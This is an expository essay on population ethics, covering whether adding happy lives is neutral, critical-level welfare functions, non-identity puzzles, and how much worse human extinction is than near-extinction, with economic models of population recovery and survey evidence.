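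The best argument that the silence reflects a moral judgement is that the law often protects victims who cannot sue. The state prosecutes murderers and people who torture animals, and it can tax a polluter without waiting for a neighbour to complain. If legislators thought that never being conceived was a grave loss to the child, they could penalise couples who choose to remain childless. Instead, they generally leave the decision to the couple. After the court in *Curlender* suggested that parents might be liable for knowingly having a severely impaired child, California's legislature banned such claims. According to the Supreme Court of California, the aim was to remove financial pressure on parents to abort or avoid conceiving.

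The moral judgement behind laws like this may be about who should decide whether to have children. Most legal systems do not force anyone to donate a kidney, even if a patient will die without it, but this doesn't mean the patient loses nothing. Legislators could similarly believe that an unconceived child misses out on a good life, but think it would be wrong to make anyone have a child for that reason.

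## Adding a happy person: does the intuition of neutrality hold together?

A common intuition, called neutrality, is that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse in itself. Laws that leave couples free to remain childless fit this intuition. Neutrality is a stronger claim than that an unconceived child is not a victim, because it also rules out a loss that has no victim. If neutrality is true, the only loss from preventing a happy life is what other people would have gained from it.

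### What a road safety budget leaves out

Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, argues that neutrality shapes policy even where nobody mentions it. Suppose a new pedestrian crossing saves a 20-year-old, who lives to 80 and has a child, who has a child in turn, and so on for ten generations. If each descendant also lives for 80 years, the crossing gives the survivor 60 more years and leads to 800 years of life for people who would not otherwise have existed. Economists valuing the crossing count only the 60 years. The only exception Broome mentions is a 1981 theoretical paper by W. B. Arthur.

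Overpopulation cannot explain why we value longer lives for existing people but not additional lives. Each new person leaves fewer resources for everyone else, but a 20-year-old saved by a safer road also uses resources for another 60 years, and we don't treat that as a reason to leave the road dangerous.

Neutrality may also explain why many economists judge outcomes by average well-being. Broome (1996), in *The Welfare Economics of Population*, suggests that they want to make people better off and have no interest in adding more people. If so, the average is a poor measure of what they want. Adding someone with a well-being of 9 to a group of three people at 5 raises the average to 6, even though none of the three is better off.

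The stakes are much larger for climate policy. Broome expects global warming to kill tens of millions of people. It will also change how many people are ever born, because people who die young have no more children and mass migration affects family size. He does not predict whether the population will rise or fall, but he thinks a change would persist in every later generation, so it would almost certainly involve more people than warming kills. Anyone who calls warming bad because of the deaths assumes that this change in population doesn't matter.

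Neutrality does not extend to miserable lives. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer imagines a button that would create Zeke, whose life would contain 60 years of suffering and no happiness, without affecting anyone else. Pressing it would clearly be wrong. The "procreation asymmetry" is the view that we have a reason not to create miserable people but no such reason to create happy ones. It is uncertain how many people share this view. In *The parent trap*, Campbell and Kaczmarek (2025) mention an experiment by Spears, but Jonas Aaron thinks it did not properly test people's intuitions about the asymmetry.

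### One person, three worlds

Suppose three possible worlds differ only in the life of a woman called Ella. She never exists in the first, has a well-being of 5 in the second, and has a well-being of 6 in the third. Both lives are good, so the intuition of neutrality implies that adding her at either level makes the world neither better nor worse.

Broome shows that this cannot mean what it naturally suggests, that a world with Ella is exactly as good as a world without her. If the world with Ella at 5 is as good as the world without her, and the world without her is as good as the world with Ella at 6, then the two worlds with Ella are equally good. But the world with Ella at 6 is plainly better, since she gains and nobody loses.

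At most one level of well-being can therefore be neutral in this sense. If that level is 5, adding Ella at 6 improves the world and adding her at 4 makes it worse. Philosophers and economists call this the critical level. A single level does not capture the original intuition, which concerns a wide range of good lives.

Larry Temkin has suggested that one world can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third, because different considerations can matter in different comparisons. In his half of Broome and Morton's *The Value of a Person* (1994), Broome replies that this is impossible because "better" is the comparative of "good", just as "taller" is the comparative of "tall", and all comparatives are transitive. He also gives a case in which the relevant consideration stays the same. In the first world, Xavier has a wellbeing of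 1 and Yara has 3. In the second, Xavier has 2 and Yara does not exist. Xavier is better off, and Yara's absence is supposed to be neutral, so the second world is better than the first. In the third, Xavier has 3 and a new person, Zoe, has 1. Xavier is better off again, and Zoe's presence is supposed to be neutral, so the third world is better than the second. The third world should therefore be better than the first, but the two are equally good, since each contains one person at 3 and one at 1.

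### Neither better nor worse, but not equal

Neutrality is consistent with the case of Ella if two options can be incomparable, meaning that neither is better but they are not equally good either. The classic example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between looking after his mother in France and joining the Free French forces in Britain. These options involve such different values that perhaps neither is better, but it would be strange to call them exactly equal. Similarly, the world without Ella might be incomparable both with Ella at 5 and with Ella at 6, even though 6 is better than 5. Accepting this means rejecting the premise that two worlds must be equally good if neither is better.

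Broome then raises a different problem. In numbers, his example might look like this:

| World | Omar's well-being | Ines's well-being |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | Does not exist |
| B | 8 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 6 |

World C is better than B, because it has more total well-being, equally shared. World B is not worse than A, because adding Ines is neutral. So C is not worse than A, since otherwise B, which is worse than C, would be worse than A too. But Omar is worse off in C than in A, perhaps because he dies at 60 instead of 80. The only other difference is that Ines exists, which is supposed to be neutral, and a bad change combined with a neutral one should be bad overall.

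Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy, because an addition that is supposed to be neutral can cancel a real loss. It can also cancel gains. Going from C to A makes Omar better off and removes Ines, yet A is not better than C. The more two worlds differ in population, the more gains and losses the difference can cancel. Since warming will probably change the population greatly, Broome concludes that it would probably count as neutral despite the people it kills. A change in taxes would probably count as neutral too, because taxes affect how many children people have.

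The same reasoning applies even more strongly to human extinction, which would change the later population more than any tax could. If later lives would fall within the neutral range, and there would be enough of them, their absence could cancel the badness of killing everyone alive, in which case extinction would not be worse than survival. People often adopt neutrality to judge a catastrophe by what it does to the living, but this version would prevent that.

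A defender can answer that incomparable options normally behave like this. If Sartre's student learned that the boat to Britain was uncomfortable, the discomfort would not settle the choice. This reply makes neutrality consistent, but the defender must then give up the idea that we can ignore added people when we evaluate a policy. Economists relied on that idea when they left out the descendants of the 20-year-old.

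Broome also considers discounting later well-being so heavily that changes in population hardly matter. That would make the killing of thousands in Caesar's Gallic Wars far worse than the killing of millions in the Second World War, which he finds not credible.

The philosopher Tomi Francis has a more direct argument that it is good to create happy people. Suppose 100 people exist, and we can create ten billion more:

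| World | The 100 existing people | The ten billion others |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 each | Do not exist |
| Equal | 41 each | 41 each |
| Large | 40 each | 100 each |

The equal world seems better than the small one, because everyone who already exists gains and everyone added has a good life. The large world seems better than the equal one, because 100 people lose one unit each and ten billion gain 59 each. So the large world is better than the small one, although it differs only in having more happy people.

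Someone who accepts greedy neutrality can reject the first step, since adding ten billion people could cancel the small gain to the 100. But it is hard to believe that the equal world is no improvement on the small one. Another reply is that the equal world is better than the small one only when the large world is not available. When it is available, the ten billion could complain that they might have had 100. This reply gives up the premise that which of two worlds is better does not depend on what else we could choose. The complaint also seems odd coming from people who have good lives and are as well off as everyone else.

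### Permitted, but not required

Broome thinks neutrality might survive as a claim about what we ought to do, even if it fails as a claim about value. A couple could make the world better by having a happy child and still do nothing wrong by remaining childless. An economist could then say that the child's absence might make the world worse, but not that anyone had a duty to prevent it.

The economist Partha Dasgupta devised a two-stage procedure that can produce this kind of permission. First, we pick the best option for each group of people who might exist. Then the decision-makers choose among these options, giving extra weight to themselves. Dasgupta does not accept neutrality, but Broome shows that the procedure fits neutrality if the decision-makers give no weight to anyone outside their own group. In the first stage of Ella's case, having her at 6 beats having her at 5. Her parents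 may then have her at 6 or not have her. If 6 were impossible, they could have her at 5. The procedure therefore conflicts with the premise that an option's acceptability doesn't depend on the alternatives.

Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, offers a deeper explanation of why we need not create happy people. It compares having children with making promises. If you promise to help a friend move house, you have a reason to help. But you have no reason to make promises just so that you can keep them. Frick thinks our reasons to give people well-being likewise depend on those people existing. Frick had already defended the asymmetry in a Harvard dissertation, *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (2014).

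In other words, we have a reason to make sure that *if* a person exists, that person's life goes well. We can satisfy this condition by creating a happy person or by creating nobody, and we violate it only by creating someone whose life goes badly. So there is a reason not to create Zeke but no reason to create Ella. Frick gives up the premise that well-being is something to promote, in the sense that we always have a reason to bring more of it about. (Frick argues separately that humanity's survival matters on other grounds.)

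Frick also wants to explain why we should create the happier of two possible people, which many person-affecting views struggle to do because of the non-identity problem. He adds a rule that if we are going to create one of two people, we have a reason to choose the one for whom we can better meet the standard that would apply once that person existed.

Frick accepts that Zeke's suffering in a world where he exists can give us a reason to avoid that world, even if we do avoid it and Zeke never exists. *Against Conditional Beneficence* objects, among other things, that Ella's happiness in a world where she exists could then equally give us a reason to bring that world about, even if we don't and she never exists. Frick can reply that if we create Zeke, there will be someone we have wronged, while if we don't create Ella, there will be nobody. This explains the difference only to someone who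 already thinks that such reasons come from wrongs to people and never from benefits to them. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, similarly argue that Frick's account, though more plausible than earlier ones, depends on a further asymmetry that it leaves unexplained.

The comparison with promises also has an unwelcome implication. Breaking a promise is bad, and keeping one only avoids that badness, so a promise has no value in itself. According to *Against Conditional Beneficence*, if we treat people the same way, a human life can make things worse but never better, apart from its usefulness to others.

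Frick's rule for choosing between two people also has a technical problem. Suppose one child would have a well-being of 10, the most that child could have, while another would have 90 but could have had 100. If each child's standard is the best life that child could have, we would fully meet the first child's standard and fall short of the second's, so the rule would favour the child at 10. Frick can avoid this by measuring both lives on the same scale. But it is then less clear why we should compare how well we meet two people's standards if we have no reason to create either of them.

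### Amy or Bobby

Thornley argues that even the claim that we may choose not to create happy people leads to problems. The argument begins with a choice between creating Amy, with a well-being of 1, and creating Bobby, with a well-being of 100. On a narrow person-affecting view, we may create either, while on a wide view we must create Bobby. Frick's rule makes his view wide.

A case called Expanded Non-Identity targets narrow views by adding the option of creating both:

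| Option | Amy | Bobby |
|---|---|---|
| Amy alone | 1 | Does not exist |
| Bobby alone | Does not exist | 100 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

Three claims seem plausible here:

- It is wrong to create Amy alone, because creating both is better for Amy, gives Bobby a good life and treats them equally.
- It is wrong to create both, because Bobby would lose 90 units so that Amy could have a mediocre life.
- Adding an option that is wrong to choose cannot make an acceptable option wrong.

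If it is wrong to create Amy alone and wrong to create both, the only acceptable option is to create Bobby alone. But on a narrow view, creating Amy alone was acceptable before we could create both. Adding a wrong option has therefore made an acceptable one wrong, so anyone with a narrow view has to reject one of the three claims. Thornley compares rejecting the last claim to an old joke about a diner who orders apple pie instead of blueberry, then switches to blueberry when the waiter mentions that there is also cherry.

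A defender of narrow views, unlike the diner, can explain the switch. Thornley describes a family of harm-minimisation views, on which we harm people by however much their well-being falls short of what it could have been, and we cannot harm anyone who never exists. When the choice is between Amy alone and Bobby alone, neither option harms anyone. Once we can create both, creating Amy alone harms her by 9, because she could have had 10. Creating both harms Bobby by 90, and creating Bobby alone harms nobody. Amy has a complaint that she did not have before, so it makes sense that creating her alone becomes wrong.

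This seems a good reply, and it uses the same idea of loss as an ordinary externality. But it has the strange consequence that someone who wanted to create Amy alone could make doing so acceptable just by destroying the means of creating both, even though nobody should have used those means.

A case called Two-Shot Non-Identity targets wide views. Suppose two levers control who will exist. If we pull the left lever, Amy will exist with a well-being of 1, and if we leave it alone, she will not. Years later we reach the right lever. If we leave it alone, Bobby will exist with 100, and if we pull it, he will not. Pulling both levers therefore gives us Amy without Bobby. Three claims clash in this case:

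- If we must create exactly one of them, we must create Bobby.
- It makes no moral difference whether we pull the levers separately or someone has tied them together.
- Whether we may pull the right lever does not depend on what we did with the left one years ago.

When the levers are tied together, we can only pull both or neither, so we must choose between Amy and Bobby. On a wide view, pulling both is wrong. If tying the levers makes no moral difference, pulling them one after the other is also wrong, so we may not pull the right lever after pulling the left. And if the past makes no moral difference, we may not pull the right lever even if we never pulled the left. We would then have to create Bobby in every case, which contradicts the permission that wide views are supposed to preserve.

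Some defenders reject the claim about the past. Thornley objects that, on their view, if a friend asked us whether to have a child, we would have to ask about children the friend had or decided against long ago. A friend who had once declined to have an even happier child might be forbidden to have this one, however wonderful its life would be.

Other defenders reject the claim about tying the levers. They say the mistake was to create Amy without first committing ourselves to creating Bobby. Once Amy exists, her existence no longer depends on our choice, and we are free to create Bobby or not. This fits ordinary judgements about people who have a child and only later learn that they could have had a healthier one. Thornley asks whom such a commitment would benefit. It would not benefit Amy, and if it benefits Bobby because existing is better for him, that looks like a reason to create him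 whether or not Amy exists.

### Alice, Bob and people who are not actual

Quine's view that only actual people count also has problems with sequences of choices. In Gustafsson's original case, following it leaves Alice with a well-being of 3 when she could have had 4. A second case has the same structure but different outcomes. In both, the chooser wants to maximize the total well-being of the people who count.

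| Plan | Original case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first choice | Alice 3, no Bob | Alice 2, no Bob |
| Continue, then favour Bob | Alice 2, Bob 5 | Alice 1, Bob 7 |
| Continue, then favour Alice | Alice 4, Bob 1 | Alice 3, no Bob |

A defender might welcome the result in the original case, because giving Alice 4 requires creating Bob and then leaving him with 1 when he could have had 5, much as Dora had a daughter to live off her earnings. Dasgupta's procedure, with no weight for outsiders, also leaves Alice alone with 3. But this defense gives up the principle that a theory should not leave everyone who counts worse off than they could have been.

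That defence fails in the second case. The chooser would favour Bob at the second choice, since a total of 8 is more than 3. Foreseeing that Alice would then get only 1, the chooser stops at the first choice and leaves her with 2. But another plan would have given her 3. Bob exists in neither of these last two outcomes, so sparing him a poor life cannot justify leaving Alice worse off. Gustafsson shows that the same problem arises if the chooser maximizes average well-being.

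Necessitarians, who count only people who will exist whichever option the chooser takes, do better here. Bob's existence still depends on the second choice, so they ignore him, favour Alice and leave her with 3. In the original case, Bob's existence is settled before the second choice, so they get the same result as Quine.

A follower of Quine could instead tell the chooser to begin the best available plan, without predicting later choices. This solves the second case, but Gustafsson constructs a longer one in which it fails. The chooser can stop at once, leaving Alice alone with 1, or continue. After continuing, the chooser can either give Alice 2 and Bob −8, or go on to a last choice between giving each of them −2 and leaving Alice alone with −1. Suppose the chooser will in fact stop at once, but would end up giving each of them −2 if they continued. At the start only Alice is actual, so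 the best plan is the one that gives her 2, and the chooser ought to continue. Bob would then be actual too, and the best remaining plan would be to leave Alice alone with −1. A chooser who followed the theory at every step would therefore leave Alice with −1 instead of 1.

Theories like Quine's can also fail to preserve the freedom not to have children. Who actually exists depends on what the chooser does, so whether an act is right can depend on whether the chooser performs it. Campbell and Kaczmarek examined the theories of this kind in the literature and found that in all of them, the mere presence of wrong options can create a duty to have happy children, even if having them makes the parents worse off.

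Giving Bob's well-being the same weight as Alice's from the start would remove the inconsistency, but it would not help Alice. In the second case, the chooser would create Bob with a well-being of 7 and leave Alice with 1. She would be worse off than if the chooser had followed Quine, though her loss would at least give Bob a good life.

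## A catastrophe that kills 99 percent of people and one that kills everyone

Whether people like Bob count matters most when there would be billions of them. Near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the people alive, and one that kills everyone. He asked which is greater, the difference between peace and near-extinction or the difference between near-extinction and extinction. He expected most people to pick the first, but he thought the second was much greater.

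With 8 billion people alive, near-extinction would kill 7.92 billion, and extinction would kill another 80 million. If we count only deaths, the step from peace to near-extinction is 99 times as bad as the step from near-extinction to extinction. Parfit disagreed because the survivors of near-extinction could rebuild. Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If all of that possible history lasted a day, the part so far would last a fraction of a second. *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden 2023) traces a common argument for making the prevention of extinction a top priority to Parfit's passage.

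### A loss without a victim

An economist can make Parfit's comparison with a social welfare function, a rule that turns the well-being of everyone who ever lives into a single number, W. Kuruc, Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Population Issues in Welfare Economics, Ethics, and Policy Evaluation*, review the main candidates. If n people ever live, with lifetime well-being u₁, u₂ and so on up to uₙ, three common rules are:

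- Total view: W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ
- Average view: W = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n
- Critical-level view: W = (u₁ − c) + (u₂ − c) + … + (uₙ − c), where c is the critical level

When c is zero, the critical-level view is the same as the total view. Zero stands for a neutral life, which *Population Ethics and the Value of Life* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2005) defines as one that is as good for the person living it as a life without any experiences.

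Suppose that if humanity survives, another 800 billion people will live (100 generations of 8 billion), each with a well-being of 50. Preventing these lives removes their numbers from the list. On the total view, W then falls by 40 trillion, although none of the remaining numbers is lower, so there is a loss without a victim. Roberts would keep the missing people on the list as zeros, which gives the same sum but isn't necessary.

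The size of the loss depends on the critical level, and so does whether it is a loss at all:

| Critical level | What each later life adds to W | Effect of preventing 800 billion such lives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | A loss of 40 trillion |
| 40 | 10 | A loss of 8 trillion |
| 60 | −10 | A gain of 8 trillion |

Extinction also kills people who are already alive. Suppose each of the 8 billion people alive would have a lifetime well-being of 50, and dying in the catastrophe reduces it to 25. Their deaths reduce total well-being by 200 billion units whatever the critical level, because these people exist whether or not the catastrophe happens. Blackorby and colleagues stress this point because readers often assume that a positive critical level makes it good to kill people whose lives fall below it. But at a critical level of 60, the gain from preventing later lives is 40 times the loss from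 the deaths, so extinction is better than survival. In this example, survival is better only if the critical level is below 50.25.

In Parfit's comparison, killing 99 percent of people causes a loss of 198 billion units from deaths. Suppose the survivors' descendants would rebuild and 800 billion more people would live. Killing the last 1 percent as well would then add a loss of 2 billion units from deaths and, on the total view, 40 trillion from the later lives that would be prevented. This additional loss is about 200 times the loss from near-extinction. With a critical level of 40, it is still about 40 times as large.

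The average view gives a less predictable answer, because the average includes everyone who has ever lived. Suppose the 100 billion people of the past had an average well-being of 20. Extinction would then reduce the average over all of history from about 47 to about 20. If they had averaged 60, extinction would raise it from about 51 to about 57. Whether humanity should continue would therefore depend on how happy people were in the distant past, such as in ancient Egypt. Blackorby and colleagues rule this out with a condition called existence independence, under which people whose well-being is the same in both outcomes should not affect the ranking. Kuruc and colleagues add that, on the average view, a single excellent generation is better than a long history of slightly less excellent ones, and that the view has few if any defenders left.

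### The price of a low critical level

A critical level of zero implies that for any population of people with wonderful lives, some much larger population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. If the 800 billion later people would each have a well-being of only 1, preventing their lives would still be a loss of 800 billion units on the total view, four times the loss from killing everyone alive. At a critical level of 40, preventing them would be a gain of 31.2 trillion units.

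It is hard to avoid the repugnant conclusion without giving up something else. In 1978 Sikora proposed the Pareto plus principle, according to which adding a person with a well-being above zero is an improvement if it affects nobody else. Blackorby and colleagues prove that this principle, together with modest assumptions, leads straight to the repugnant conclusion. Their proof works for any numbers, for example these:

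1. Start with 10 billion people at 100 and add 990 billion people at 1. By Pareto plus, this is an improvement.
2. Share the well-being equally, so that each of the trillion people has 1.99. The total is the same and there is no inequality, so the result is at least as good.
3. Raise everyone from 1.99 to 2. This is better for every person.

A trillion people at 2 are therefore better than 10 billion people at 100.

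Blackorby and colleagues respond by rejecting Pareto plus and choosing a critical level above zero. They think Pareto plus is not a real extension of the Pareto principle, because it seems to assume that people who do not exist have interests.

Pareto plus can also be defended without appealing to such interests. Suppose that adding someone with a well-being of 20 does not make the world worse. It would be better if that person had 30 instead. So adding someone at 30 makes the world better, and Kuruc and colleagues show that the same reasoning works for any level above zero. To reject this argument, Blackorby and colleagues have to say that adding a person with a good life can make the world worse. With a critical level of 40, adding ten people at 30 lowers W by 100, while adding one miserable person at −30 lowers it by only 70. Their view therefore implies that, if we had to do one or the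 other, it would be better to create the miserable person. Philosophers call this the sadistic conclusion, and it seems at least as hard to accept as the repugnant conclusion.

Kuruc and colleagues doubt that avoiding the repugnant conclusion should decide the matter. They cite a proof by Spears and Budolfson that every welfare function meeting some minimal conditions implies a version of that conclusion. They also cite a 2021 statement in which a large group of philosophers and economists agreed that an adequate theory of population need not avoid it.

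### What applied economists do

Economists have usually left missing lives out of their analyses. Kuruc and colleagues quote the economist Angus Deaton on China's Great Leap Forward, whose policies starved around 35 million people to death and prevented perhaps 40 million births. Economists have tools for valuing the deaths, even if they argue over the details, but no agreed way to treat the prevented births.

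Kuruc and colleagues recommend evaluating a policy under several welfare functions to see whether the ranking changes. The total and average views often agree, even though they treat population size in opposite ways. Suppose 100 people live now at 10 each, and everyone in the next generation will have 12. If that generation has 80 members instead of 50, the total rises from 1,600 to 1,960, and the average rises from 10.67 to 10.89 because more of the people who ever live belong to the happier generation. So when life is improving, slowing a decline in population is better on both views. The two can disagree if a larger population leaves less for each person. Kuruc and colleagues also cite the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that spending to prevent extinction is justified under a wide range of views, though Méjean and other economists found somewhat less agreement.

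When the functions give different rankings, a researcher can vary the critical level and report the value at which the ranking reverses, which is 50.25 in the extinction example. Readers can then see how much of the result depends on ethical assumptions.

Kuruc and colleagues do not give later lives less weight merely because they come later, but they do discount them for the chance that humanity dies out first. If the risk of extinction is 1 percent a year, a life that begins 100 years from now gets a weight of about 37 percent. In the economic model of *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), this risk always makes people more impatient, whereas having children can partly offset the impatience that comes from each person's own mortality. People who take the risk seriously may therefore prefer to consume now, which leaves less for preventing extinction.

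### Would the population recover?

Parfit's answer also depends on what happens after near-extinction. Alexandrie and Eden accept, for the sake of argument, that value rises with the number of good lives and that most of those lives lie in the far future. They challenge a further assumption they call Recovery, which is that after any catastrophe short of extinction, the population eventually returns to the level it would otherwise have had.

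Suppose instead that the population stays 99 percent lower permanently, so that only 8 billion later people live instead of 800 billion. On the total view, near-extinction then means a loss of 39.8 trillion units, and killing the last 1 percent means a further loss of 0.4 trillion. The step from peace to near-extinction is again 99 times as bad as the step from near-extinction to extinction, even though the ethical view is the same as before.

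Whether the population recovers depends on how many children the survivors have. Imagine a pandemic that kills half of humanity but leaves farms and factories intact. Each survivor has twice as much land and machinery to work with, so wages rise. Alexandrie and Eden compare three models of what happens next:

- In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. The survivors are richer and have more children until numbers return to their old level, so Recovery holds.
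- If social norms determine family size, the extra wealth makes no difference, and the population stays at half of what it would have been.
- In the Barro-Becker model, the standard economic model of modern fertility, parents can afford more children, but higher wages also make time spent on children more costly. With Alexandrie and Eden's choice of numbers, the population partly recovers from losses below about 13 percent, while larger losses grow in the long run.

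A nuclear war might destroy capital as well as people. If it destroyed half of each, the survivors would have the same wages and wealth per head as before, and no economic reason to have larger families. The population would then stay at half the size it would have been without the war. Alexandrie states in a later summary that, in the Malthusian model, this also requires the loss of half the natural resources.

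To compare ways of spending money, Alexandrie and Eden divide the percentage of all present and future lives that would be lost in a catastrophe by the percentage of current people it would kill. For extinction the ratio is 100/100, or 1. For a war that permanently halves the population it is 50/50, also 1. If the population fully recovered and humanity's future is long, the war's ratio would be close to zero. They assume that governments care only about current lives and have already spread their money so that an extra dollar saves equally many of them, whichever catastrophe it helps prevent. A small donor who cares about all generations should then give to preventing the catastrophe with the highest ratio. Without Recovery, extinction does not necessarily have the highest ratio.

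Alexandrie and Eden also work out a deliberately odd example. Saving a life with bed nets costs about $5,000. Giving that person an average share of the world's capital, so that they and any descendants don't reduce other people's shares, costs another $40,000. At $45,000 a life, $100 saves about 0.0022 lives, which permanently enlarges the world's population by a tiny fraction. If 10²⁴ people will live in the future, that adds about 275 billion lives. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill estimate that $100 spent on preventing engineered or natural pandemics adds 200 million. Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking their own figure literally, because it requires the Barro-Becker model to hold forever.

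Nobody knows which model will fit the far future. Most economists consider the Malthusian model irrelevant to modern birth rates, which have fallen as incomes have risen, but it could apply again if evolution favours people who want large families. Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term population projections*, find that the timing of a rebound in birth rates would have a lasting effect on the eventual size of the world's population. *Population After a Catastrophe* takes a pessimistic view of recovery, arguing that survivors would largely keep today's preference for small families. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, lists neglecting population dynamics as one of the errors that inflate estimates of the value of preventing extinction.

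A different objection appears in an online discussion of *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, the version published in 2025. Spending on pandemic preparedness reduces the risk of mild, severe and extinction-level pandemics together, so a donor cannot buy protection against only one size of catastrophe. This makes the ratios less useful for choosing between projects, but it does not restore the case for Recovery. Alexandrie and Eden's argument also does not imply that extinction is any less bad. Extinction in the example still means a loss of 40 trillion units in later lives on the total view, but a smaller catastrophe with permanent effects can cause as large a loss for each person it kills.

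### How people judge the three outcomes

Parfit's guess about public opinion was right, at least for people who answer without prompting. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked people to rank no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity and one that kills everyone. They used 80 percent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more plausible. Participants who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 percent or the one between 80 and 100 percent. Those who chose the second counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

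The main samples were 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five versions of the question. Besides the basic version, there was one with zebras in place of humans, one in which the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them, and one with a reminder that humanity could have a long future unless everyone died. In the "utopia" version, survivors would have a very long future, better than today in every way. The researchers gave only the basic and utopia versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause.

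| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

These percentages leave out participants who gave a different ranking, about a third of the students in the basic version. The effect of sterilization in the American sample was too small to rule out chance, but the other differences from the basic version were statistically significant in both countries. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and neglect the long-term consequences unless something draws their attention to those consequences.

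Doubts about recovery could also explain part of the pattern. In the basic version, participants were not told what happens after 80 percent of humanity dies, while in the utopia version they were assured that the population would return to its original size. A participant who rejected Recovery could accept the total view and still find the 80 percent catastrophe worse by comparison. We also can't tell from the answers whether people thought that anyone would lose by never existing. The utopia version also mentioned the loss of all human knowledge and culture, which someone could regret without giving any weight to merely possible people. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, and the average answer was close to the middle of the scale.

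That survey also found that 78 percent considered human extinction bad. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports somewhat lower figures of 66 and 69 percent in two American samples and 70 percent in a Chinese one. The reasons American participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who die. Coleman and colleagues did not repeat Parfit's comparison, so the evidence on it still comes mainly from the 2019 experiments.

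### Is a fall in social welfare an external cost?

One reason to call the 40 trillion an external cost is that a regulator could use it in the same way as the neighbour's laundry bill. If an experiment carries a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, the expected loss is 200,000 units from deaths and, on the total view, another 40 million from the loss of later lives. An experimenter charged only for the deaths would go ahead for a benefit of 1 million units, and expected social welfare would fall. Charging for the later lives too would prevent this and, like the tax on smoke, would work without compensating anyone.

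But the smoke costs the neighbour $100 regardless of the regulator's ethical views, while the 40 trillion depends on the critical level. If the loss were an external cost, the gain at a critical level of 60 would have to be an external benefit of extinction, which nobody would exist to receive. Blackorby and colleagues show that one can count later lives in social welfare and still deny that anybody gains by coming into existence.

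The objection seems right about the word "externality", because an external cost has to fall on other people. The 200 billion units lost through the deaths meet that definition, apart from the share that falls on whoever caused the catastrophe. The 40 trillion units don't, but they are still a loss of social welfare, and a regulator who accepts the total view has just as much reason to charge for them.

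## An extinction that harms nobody alive: does a wrong need a victim?

In a catastrophe that kills everyone, the deaths make it hard to judge how much the lost future matters by itself. A thought experiment avoids this problem by having everybody alive freely decide not to have children. They all live out their full lives, machines care for the last of them, nobody suffers, and humanity is gone after about 120 years, so only the later lives are missing.

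Philosophers disagree about whether anything would be wrong with an extinction that harms nobody alive. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) sorts the positions into three groups. On equivalence views, extinction is bad or wrong only because of how it comes about, so a painless and voluntary extinction is neither. On further-loss views, the end of humanity is a loss in addition to any deaths and suffering. On pro-extinctionist views, it would be better if humanity ceased to exist.

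### Bad, wrong and costly

Three claims about extinction are easily confused: that it is bad, that causing it wrongs someone, and that it leaves someone worse off. If a better bakery opens across the street and the old baker's income falls by $20,000, he is worse off, but nobody has wronged him. A surgeon who operates drunk and happens to do a perfect job wrongs the patient but leaves her no worse off. If the last plant of a rare species dies on an island that nobody visits, we might think this is bad even though it wrongs nobody and leaves nobody worse off.

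Parfit used the name "No Complainants Claim" for the principle that an act is wrong only if it wrongs someone who exists or will exist. If this is true, a voluntary extinction without victims is not wrong, however bad it may be. Parfit saw the principle's appeal but thought it covered only part of morality. We could satisfy it by doing nothing, but morality may also give us reasons to do what is good for people.

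### What each person could object to

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong:

1. Millions of people would never be born.
2. Civilization and rational life would come to an end.
3. People alive at the time might die or be in pain.
4. The experience might traumatize them psychologically.

She argues that only pain, death and psychological trauma count. Her argument relies on contractualism, a theory that the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed. Roughly, an act is wrong on this theory if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. For example, a pedestrian could reject a principle that lets drivers text while driving, because it puts her life at risk and waiting would barely inconvenience them. In Scanlon's version, objections have to come from individuals and concern how a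 principle would affect them, so nobody can reject a principle merely because it makes the world worse.

This rules out the loss of civilization as a reason in its own right, though people who would grieve for it can object to that grief. It also rules out objections on behalf of people who are never born. We assess a principle that allows us not to create someone by asking what burdens people would bear if we followed it, and a person who never exists bears none. Finneron-Burns adds that existence is something a person needs in order to have interests, rather than an interest itself, so nobody is disadvantaged by never existing.

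It follows that a nuclear war that killed everyone would be wrong because of what it did to its victims, but the voluntary extinction described above would not be wrong. A real voluntary extinction might still be wrong if people who had agreed to it became desperate as schools closed and streets emptied.

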